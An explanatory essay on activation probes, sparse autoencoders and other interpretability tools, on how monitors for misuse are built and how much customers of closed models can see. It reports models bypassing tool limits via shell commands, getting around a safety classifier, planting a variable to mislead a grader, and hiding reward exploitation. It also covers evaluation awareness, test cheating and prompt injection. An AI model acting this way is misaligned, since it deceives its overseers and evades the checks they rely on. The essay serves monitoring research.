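# Safety tools that need a model's internals, and what customers of closed models can use

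## What does a customer of a closed model get to see?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, inspect it and alter it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control. They sell the use of these closed models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back.

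Several methods for making models safer use the numbers inside a running model rather than its text. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that detects some property, such as harmful intent, from those numbers. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) observe that these numbers carry information beyond the model's outputs. The baseline they describe records the numbers at one stage of the model for a set of labelled examples and fits a logistic regression to them. A customer of a closed model does not receive the numbers a probe needs, but may still benefit from one, depending on who runs it and what they pass on.

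A provider develops a closed model and offers it to customers. A deployer is a customer that builds the model into its own product or operations. A host runs open-weight models for customers on its own machines. For example, Fireworks AI does this on Microsoft's Foundry platform with a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls this managed hosting and distinguishes it from self-hosting, where the customer runs the weights on its own or rented hardware. Customers of a closed model cannot self-host it. An external evaluator tests a model for risks, usually by agreement with the provider.

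### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose a company that maintains payroll software for other firms runs a coding agent on a closed model. The agent is a program that sends the model a task, carries out the commands in the model's reply, sends back the results, and repeats this until the task is finished. It can open the source code, run programs and query a database of clients' salary records. An engineer asks the agent to find out why the March export leaves out employees with two contracts, and to fix it.

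The company's software puts that sentence into a much longer text, with standing instructions, a list of available tools and some source files, and sends it to the provider. The provider's machines split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "computation" might become "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2023). Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has 201,088 tokens, according to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026).

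The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the model's weights to update every token's vector, drawing on the vectors of the tokens before it. The updated vectors are called activations, and there is one for each token at each layer. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) examined seven open models, whose activation vectors held between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. A model with 50 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers would produce 250,000 numbers per token, or 250 million for a text of a thousand tokens.

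Almost all of this is lost immediately. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists activations among the evidence that exists only briefly and that operators rarely save. A provider that has kept the text and the exact version of the model can recover the activations, at least approximately, by running the text through the model again. The payroll company cannot do this, however careful its own records are.

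From the last layer's vector at the last token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the choice of token more random. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of p(i). It is 0 for a certainty, about −0.69 for an even chance and about −4.6 for one chance in a hundred. gpt-oss-120b produces 201,088 of these values at each step. An API can return none of them, only the one for the chosen token, or those for a few of the most likely tokens.

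In the last step, called sampling, the software picks a token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and providers often hide or summarise it. The answer in this case is a command to search the source code. The company's software runs the command and sends the result back as new input.

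| | Provider of a closed model | Host of an open-weight model | Deployer using a closed model | External evaluator of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own tests only |
| Activations | Yes, while the model runs | Yes, while the model runs | No | Rarely |
| Log-probabilities | All | All | None, or a few per token | Sometimes |
| Chain of thought | Full | Full | Often hidden or summarised | Sometimes in full |
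| Final reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own tests only |
| What the agent's commands did | Only what comes back as input | Only what comes back as input | Yes, if it keeps logs | No |

"Yes" here means that the party is in a position to look, though contracts and privacy settings may forbid a provider or host to keep or study a customer's traffic. A company that rents an open-weight model does not automatically see more than a company that rents a closed one, because the activations are computed on the host's machines and the host decides what to return. But a company renting an open-weight model can instead download the same weights and run them itself, which the payroll company cannot do with its closed model.

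The deployer has the best view in the table's last row. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's agent begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can match up its logs, prompts and tool records and replay the parts it controls. Only the provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who investigates afterwards with only inputs and outputs has to reason from substitute models, and reaches a weaker conclusion than the firm or the provider.

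### What "weight access" lumps together

People often say that probes and similar tools require access to the weights. The phrase covers five different powers, and they come apart.

Reading activations means copying the vectors as the model computes them, which leaves the reply unchanged. Steering is based on writing to activations, which means altering a vector partway through the computation and letting the remaining layers continue from the altered version. For example, a steering tool might replace the vector h with h + αv, where v is a direction that researchers have linked to some trait and α sets the strength.

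A gradient with respect to a model's weights records, for each weight, how fast some quantity that depends on the output, such as the log-probability of a forbidden answer, would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradients can also be computed with respect to activations or input vectors. Training uses gradients to improve a model, and testers use them to search for inputs that break it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such searches are generally stronger and more efficient than trial and error from outside.

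Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples. Customers can do this without seeing the weights. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's API for GPT-3.5, which let customers submit examples and then use the altered model. Someone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can do everything the other forms of access allow, and nobody can withdraw those abilities afterwards.

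Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider have any process run on a model. It differs from full access only in that the outsider cannot copy the model's parameters. According to their comparison of evaluation techniques, the outsider can still use gradient-based attacks, study the model's internal mechanisms and fine-tune it.

These tools need access to the internals of a running model, but the person who benefits doesn't need to have the weights. The provider could run a probe on the payroll company's requests, on the provider's own machines, and return a verdict (flagged or not) or the score behind it. OpenAI already runs probes for its own internal monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of that monitoring, and SecurityWeek reports that the company's activation classifiers inspect a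 model's internal activity at every sampled token. Customers get coarser information. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a check that OpenAI runs on agents' reasoning and actions, from which customers can receive alerts but no activations.

Other disclosures can still be harmful even if a developer keeps the weights private. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal quantities, such as the products of weights and their input activations, may allow an outsider to reconstruct parameters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even log-probabilities can reveal a model's hidden dimension, the length of its activation vectors. Giving a customer a stream of raw vectors is therefore a very different disclosure from giving them a single alert.

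### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual terms for these levels of access come from software testing. As Casper and colleagues use them, black-box access means choosing inputs and observing outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as some activations or token probabilities. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. De facto white-box access counts as grey-box access that is very close to white-box, because the weights stay with the developer.

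Authors define black-box and grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count a full view of the chain of thought as black-box, since it is text the model writes, and count the responses of a provider's safety filters as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the ordinary deployer a grey-box investigator because it has its own logs, prompts and tool records. That label makes sense for reconstructing an incident but is misleading for internal signals, because the payroll company could log every command its agent ever ran without seeing a single activation. By Casper and colleagues' definitions, the company has black-box access, plus limited grey-box access if its API returns log-probabilities. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary by the British defence and security think tank RUSI of an event in May 2026, found that there was still no shared operational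 definition of access.

External evaluators often see little more than customers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues say the same. They add that evaluators sometimes also see the chain of thought, and that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

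Researchers disagree about how much a user loses by having only black-box access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recommend it as the minimum for any audit. One strength they see is that if a system gives a bad answer to a query, nobody can deny that the system produced it, whereas other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. They accept that auditors will often need more, such as log-probabilities. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that queries can reveal a failure but never rule one out. Their example is a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor could test it on many conversations and find no pandering, but it would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. I think both points apply to a deployer, who has to deal with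 failures that have already happened and with ones that have not shown up yet.

### What the payroll company wants to know

The company has four worries about its agent, and the black box hampers it to a different degree with each.

A customer who wants to know whether an agent is deceiving them can check some of its claims against their own logs, such as whether the tests it reports as passed were actually run. They have much less evidence for checking the agent's explanation of why it chose one fix over another, because no log records that. The chain of thought might help if the provider shows it, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*). OpenAI's tests suggest that models are getting better at manipulating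 their reasoning and at working without any written reasoning.

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it processes, which is called prompt injection. For example, a client's source file might contain a comment with instructions to send the salary table to an outside address. The company using the closed model can scan the file for suspicious text, but it cannot observe whether the comment has begun to affect the model's computation before the model outputs a command.

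Customers can catch some of an agent's fabrications more easily than others. If the agent calls a function that does not exist, the program fails visibly, but an invented tax rule may sit in the code unnoticed for months. If the API offers log-probabilities, they give a partial clue. A guess sometimes shows up as probability spread over many alternatives, but a model can also assign high probability to something false.

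The engineer asked the agent to repair the export, but it might exceed that task by "correcting" clients' records or widening its own permissions. The company's logs are better evidence of this than anything the provider holds, because they record what each command did. But they record it only after the command has run, so a signal from inside the model would be useful mainly if it came earlier.

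## Which safety techniques need which kind of access?

A warning that reaches the payroll company before its agent runs a command has to come from the text the model writes leading up to the command, or from the activations behind that text. The table lists techniques roughly from the least access to the most. "Minimum access" means the access needed to run an existing technique.

| Technique | What it detects or changes | Minimum access | Could a provider run it for a customer? | Maturity |
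|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | Harmful requests, suspicious replies and commands | Output text | Yes, and the customer can too | Runs on live traffic |
| Paired tests | Whether behaviour changes when the prompt does | Output text | Yes, and the customer can too | Common in evaluations |
| Uncertainty scores | Possible guesses and fabrications | Log-probabilities | Yes, by returning them | Usable where an API returns them |
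| Chain-of-thought monitor | Plans, deception or suspicions that the reasoning mentions | Full chain of thought | Yes | Runs on live traffic |
| Editing the chain of thought | Whether a particular thought affects behaviour | Writing to the chain of thought | Yes, in tests | Research |
| Probe | One property, chosen in advance | Reading activations | Yes | Runs on live traffic at OpenAI |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many concepts, without choosing them in advance | Reading activations | Yes, cheaply | Internal audits and samples of training transcripts |
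| Activation oracle | Answers to questions about activations | Reading activations | On selected passages | Research |
| Natural language autoencoder | Free-text descriptions of activations | Reading activations | On selected passages | Pre-release audits |
| Steering | Changes behaviour, such as how cautious a model is | Writing to activations | Yes | Research and pre-release tests |
| Gradient-based stress test | Inputs that make the model fail | Gradients | Yes, before release | Established research method |
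| Fine-tuning test | Abilities that safety training has suppressed | Fine-tuning | Yes, before release | Research and evaluation |
| Comparing weights | Where training altered the model | Full weights of both versions | Yes, as a report | Research |

A provider could run every technique in the table, but the techniques differ in cost and in whether their results would reach a customer in time to be useful.

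Building a tool can take more access than running it. Training a sparse autoencoder, for example, requires many activations. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders usually start as copies of the model they examine, so a customer who received only raw activations from a closed model could not build either in the usual way.

The categories of black-box, grey-box and white-box access are too coarse to sort these techniques. Casper and colleagues include some activations in grey-box access, but their chart of techniques uses token probabilities as its example of that level and so rules out the study of internal mechanisms there. Access to the chain of thought also falls between the categories. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it ten business days of API access with visible reasoning, which is enough access for a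 chain-of-thought monitor but not for a probe.

### Three ways to read activations

One activation vector carries many pieces of information at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the activation vector and b is a constant. Each d is a direction, or feature, that the SAE learns in training, and each a measures how strongly its feature is present. Training keeps the sum close to h while pushing most of the a's to zero. Researchers name the features after training, by looking at the texts on which each one is most active, rather than choosing them in advance. An SAE can therefore find a property that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot.

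Anthropic used SAEs to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview, according to its system card (the company's report on the model's abilities and risks). The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. They sampled training transcripts at intervals and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. In one flagged episode, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features labelled "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation" were active both while the model considered this workaround and while it carried it out.

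Researchers can use a flag like this only to decide where to look. The threshold is relative, so about one ordinary transcript in a hundred will cross it for any given feature. A feature for deception may also become active when a model reads or writes fiction about a liar. Anthropic used another model to sort the flagged transcripts into groups, threw out the uninteresting ones and read the most worrying ones by hand.

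An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to take activation vectors as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, leave placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add a vector from the target model at each one:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the vector from the target model. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. The rest of the prompt is a question, such as whether a text is positive in tone. The team trained its oracles on about a million examples. In some of them, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the point where the vector came from. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion.

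The researchers then tried the oracles on models with secrets. One test used 20 versions of a small open model, each of which had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. But Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that in that second test, methods that used only prompts could get the model to reveal its secret, and the oracle was not the best method overall.

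Anthropic also warns that an oracle may add its own inferences to what it reads from a model. If the model encodes several facts about a user but never combines them, an oracle that has learned to guess demographics might combine them itself and report that the model inferred the user is Irish. A linear probe or an SAE is less able to make that mistake because it does so little computation of its own.

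A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. It consists of two language models that learn together. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair to minimise the average squared error:

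L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor. The team measures how much of the variation in activations the reconstruction accounts for, as a share of the total. Always guessing the average vector scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after a first round of training on summaries written by another model, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

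That formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The two models could have developed a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. Accuracy is a bigger problem, because the explanations often include invented details about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make these less common. Claims are more reliable when they describe general themes rather than specifics, and when they recur at several tokens.

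Even so, NLAs helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it, and in the Russian case before the prompt contained any plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

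Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An automated auditor with an NLA, but without the training data, worked out the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAEs did not reliably help. An SAE may miss concepts that were rare in its training data. Their SAEs had been trained on generic text, while earlier auditors had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents behind the hidden motive.

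### Gradients, fine-tuning and comparing versions

In a gradient-based stress test, the tester picks an output that the model should never produce, calculates which small changes to the input would make that output more likely, applies them and repeats. Some versions change the model's activations directly instead of the input. Users of a closed model cannot change its activations, so this can be a harsher test than anything the model will meet in use. Casper and colleagues argue that a model that withstands white-box attacks gives stronger assurance. They also report that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour).

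Testers without gradients can still try many variants of a prompt and keep the ones that work, using log-probabilities as a guide if the API returns them. They can also search for harmful inputs on an open-weight model and then test them on the closed one.

Safety training can teach a model to withhold an ability that it still has. In a fine-tuning test, the tester briefly trains the model on the kind of task it refuses and then tests it again. If the ability appears after too little training to have taught it from scratch, the model probably had it all along. Casper and colleagues list searching for dormant harmful capabilities among the main reasons to give auditors fine-tuning access. The test also gives some idea of what someone could get the model to do by modifying it after release. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for giving evaluators both fine-tuning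 access and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Those versions would show more directly whether the model has abilities it withholds.

Someone with the full weights of two versions of a model can subtract one set from the other to see where training changed the weights and by how much, but this shows little about what the changes do. Running both versions on the same text and comparing their activations is often more informative. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between the two sets of activations, which requires access to both versions' activations but not a copy of the weights. One of their models had been trained on risky financial advice, and the oracle identified this from a harmless prompt. Across six such models, the oracle did about as well as an existing method that needed separate tuning for each task.

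Anthropic compared the finished version of Mythos Preview with its base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to be an assistant. It took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both versions continue them. The finished model was more likely to cheat at tasks and overstep its instructions, and slightly less likely to deceive or do something destructive. The researchers had trouble tracing these changes to particular internal features, and in some cases got further by searching the training data for key phrases. A customer who notices that a model behaves differently after an update has access to neither the model's earlier stages nor its training data.

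### What activations show that the text leaves out

The best-measured gap between what a model's text shows and what its activations show is in evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model is treating a situation as a test. Anthropic calls this awareness verbalised if the model's reply or reasoning mentions it, and unverbalised if it shows up only in internal readouts. Apollo Research quotes 6.5% for Mythos Preview and 16% from the later NLA work, but these are percentages of different things.

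| Figure | Model | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | Claude Mythos Preview | Turns in automated audits | Activations indicate awareness, text does not |
| 0.8% | Claude Mythos Preview | Turns in automated audits | Text indicates awareness, activation readout does not |
| 0.3% | Claude Mythos Preview | Turns in automated audits | Both indicate awareness |
| About 29% | Claude Mythos Preview | Separate conversations in those audits | Some unverbalised awareness |
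| About 0.3% | Claude Mythos Preview | Turns in Anthropic's internal coding sessions | Activations indicate awareness |
| 16% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Transcripts of one test for destructive coding | Any of 50 sampled tokens indicates awareness, text never does |
| 26% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified | Any of 50 sampled tokens indicates awareness |
| 43% | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Transcripts of automated audits | Readouts connect awareness to a choice the model made |

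In the automated audits, one model plays the user and tests another in invented scenarios. Anthropic dropped the transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing. It then ran a verbaliser on the activation at a single token just before each of Mythos Preview's replies, and a grader checked the output for signs of evaluation awareness. Another grading step checked the replies. There were no signs on 83.0% of turns, unclear signs on 9.4% and clear signs on 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial set of notes on the system card, splits the 7.6% into the 6.5%, 0.8% and 0.3% in the table.

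The activations indicated awareness of being tested on 6.8% of turns and the text on 1.1%, counting turns where both did in each figure. But there were more unclear turns than clear ones. When the text mentioned a test, the activation readout agreed only about a quarter of the time. This may be because a readout taken before the reply can't detect a suspicion that arises partway through it.

The share that shows some latent awareness also depends heavily on what is counted. It is 6.5% of turns, about 29% of separate conversations, and more than half of full investigations, which can contain several conversations. Anthropic thinks debriefing conversations near the end of some investigations may account for part of the last figure.

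The 16% comes from Opus 4.6, an older model, in one test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the explanation for any of them indicated awareness of being tested. They call this rule arbitrary, and sampling more tokens would probably have raised the figure. As a control, they examined 50 real coding sessions. The method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, and they treated that 4% as a rough noise floor. The rate was above 5% in ten of their 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the text never mentioned a test.

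Nobody can check these readouts against what the model actually believed, so the researchers made test prompts more realistic and looked at whether measured awareness fell. It fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. But in a test where the model could resort to blackmail, the text revealed awareness more often than the NLA did. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model believes it is in a test. In Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, a separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, which is another reason for caution.

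More recently, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A 6 means that the readouts connect evaluation awareness to something the model chose to do. The earlier 6.5% figure used a different scale, so these numbers don't show that awareness has grown from 6.5% to 43%. cheema also criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

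Some experiments measure how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, and they need different kinds of access. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Anthropic used steering to suppress signs of evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, with only limited effects on deception. Any customer can run a simpler experiment with prompts alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a coding environment, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in a single environment,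 and it didn't measure how often the models suspect they are being tested when nobody tells them.

Activations can also reveal what a model is doing in ordinary work, though its text is sometimes enough. During training, Mythos Preview used a macro in a task whose instructions prohibited them, then added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", to the script. The verbaliser's output described an attempt to mislead a grader, which the model's text never mentioned. However, the macro was visible in the script, and Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning influenced the model's behaviour.

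In another case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then planned a workaround. SAE features related to evasion and secrecy became active, although the text mentioned neither. The verbaliser, however, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features had tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The classifier also blocked the workaround.

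### From research tool to live monitor

The compute each tool needs largely determines whether it can monitor live traffic. Probes and SAEs add almost nothing to the compute needed to run a model. An activation oracle uses more compute to give a single answer than the model used to produce the activation. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a thousand-token request at one layer would take half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and an agent's session can easily exceed that. A provider could limit the compute needed by running a probe on all traffic and an oracle or NLA only on the passages the probe flags.

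SAEs take little enough compute to run on live traffic alongside text monitors and probes, but for Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran them on samples of training transcripts, and people still had to read the results. The method is also still changing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes, as a developing idea, a variant that averages over whole turns. Oracles and NLAs suit an investigator who has time to examine a few passages closely.

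There is some evidence that activations can give a warning before an agent does damage. Anthropic studied destructive actions in its own coding sessions, such as changing a live database when asked only for a diagnosis. It compared the turns just before these actions with turns before a harmless pause for thought in similar sessions. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, activation patterns associated with positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", were stronger on average before the destructive actions, and patterns associated with caution and rigour were weaker. Because these differences are averages, a provider would need to know how often the signal misses a destructive action and how often it appears before a harmless one before using it to hold back a customer's command.

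## How do activation monitors work, and how well?

In 2026, several companies published figures on how often their probes miss harmful activity and how often they flag harmless activity. Most of these probes detect people misusing a model, for example to break into computers, so the figures are only indirectly relevant to the payroll company's worries about its own agent.

An activation monitor consists of one or more probes running on live traffic, with rules for what happens when a score gets too high. The probes are simple enough to work through by hand.

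### Building a probe

The builder first needs labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Security experts selected and labelled short attack prompts. The harmless examples included ordinary chat and coding requests, as well as "hard negatives", which are legitimate prompts that look like attacks, such as a question about how hackers carried out a famous breach. Without hard negatives, a probe could learn to detect the topic of security rather than the intention to attack.

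Harmful examples for training probes may be scarce, especially examples of behavior that models rarely show. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found that, on spam and honesty tasks with very few positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the two groups the same size.

The builder then runs every example through the model and saves the activation vectors from one or more layers. This is easy for a small model but hard for a very large one. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying models' internals, explains in *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* that recording activations for 3 billion tokens would take about a year at 100 tokens per second. The company therefore adapted the software that serves models to customers, which can process tens of thousands of tokens per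 second.

Training finds a weight for each number in the vector, and a constant b, the bias. Together they turn the activation vector h into a score p:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1. Engineers call z a logit, the same word they use for a model's raw score for a token. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of this loss over the examples:

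L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Here y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The loss for a harmful example is about 0.05 if the probe scores it 0.95, and about 3 if the probe scores it 0.05. Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights.

Suppose that a model's vectors hold only three numbers, and that training has produced w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −3. The probe scores a text of four tokens like this:

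| Token | h | z = w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1, 0) | −3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (2.5, 0, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |

For the third token, z is 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 − 3 = 3. To get a single score for the text, the monitor has to combine the four. The mean of the logits is −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38. The maximum is 3, which gives 0.95. Another option is attention, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the activations:

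z(text) = Σ exp(q·hⱼ) zⱼ / Σ exp(q·hⱼ)

The vector q also comes from training. If q is (1, 0, 0), the third token gets 63% of the total weight, and the text's score is 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, the maximum and attention both flag this text, but the mean does not.

Choosing a monitor's threshold means trading false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error rate, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks, and 2 on false alarms on hard negatives (harmless requests that resemble attacks). They accepted some false alarms for security professionals, but tried to make them very rare for everyone else.

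Most monitors also have to score a reply while the model is still writing it, which complicates training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them become dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph toward 0.5, because half the examples that begin that way are labeled "harmful".

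They gave each position in the text a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's logit there. Positions the probe scores as harmless therefore get almost no weight, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large one. They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token window because a running average needs only one stored number. On recorded attacks, the probe did best with both changes.

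### Very long prompts

Averages can hide a harmful request in a long text. If the four-token text above continued with 996 more tokens like its first, its mean score would fall from 0.38 to 0.05 and its attention score from 0.80 to 0.05, but its maximum score would stay at 0.95.

Kramár and colleagues found the same thing on a much larger scale. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests placed before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

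| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum when in use | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest ten-token window of attention (the team's choice) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
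| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Taking the maximum solves the problem of missed attacks but makes false flags more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of a million tokens would have a 63% chance of a false flag. As a compromise, the team prefers to compute an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten tokens and take the highest of these averages. This prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting a short harmful passage, and usually prevents a single odd token from triggering a flag.

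Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much, mainly because the recorded activations did not fit in the memory of the team's chips.

Across all tests, the chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the linear probe that used the mean. As text monitors, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%. According to one caption in the paper, the probes outperformed language models, but both models had slightly lower errors in these results. The uncertainties are wide, so the two approaches were probably about equally accurate on these tests, but the probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper. Google DeepMind has since put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini.

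### What a probe costs to run

A text monitor has to run the whole conversation through a separate model. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed to write its reply, so it adds only its own arithmetic. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe on every layer of a model with 46 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

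In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes were about as accurate as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model the probes monitored.

Running a probe can still slow a busy service or require more hardware. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI tested a probe on Beam, the company's own large model, and held back each output token until its probe score was ready. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing the model's four processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

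*Training and Deploying Production Cyber Monitors on Kimi K3* (Goodfire, October 2026) describes activation monitors for the open-weight model Kimi K3. They caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. They cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $5,420 and about $200,000 for text monitors.

### Why most flags are false

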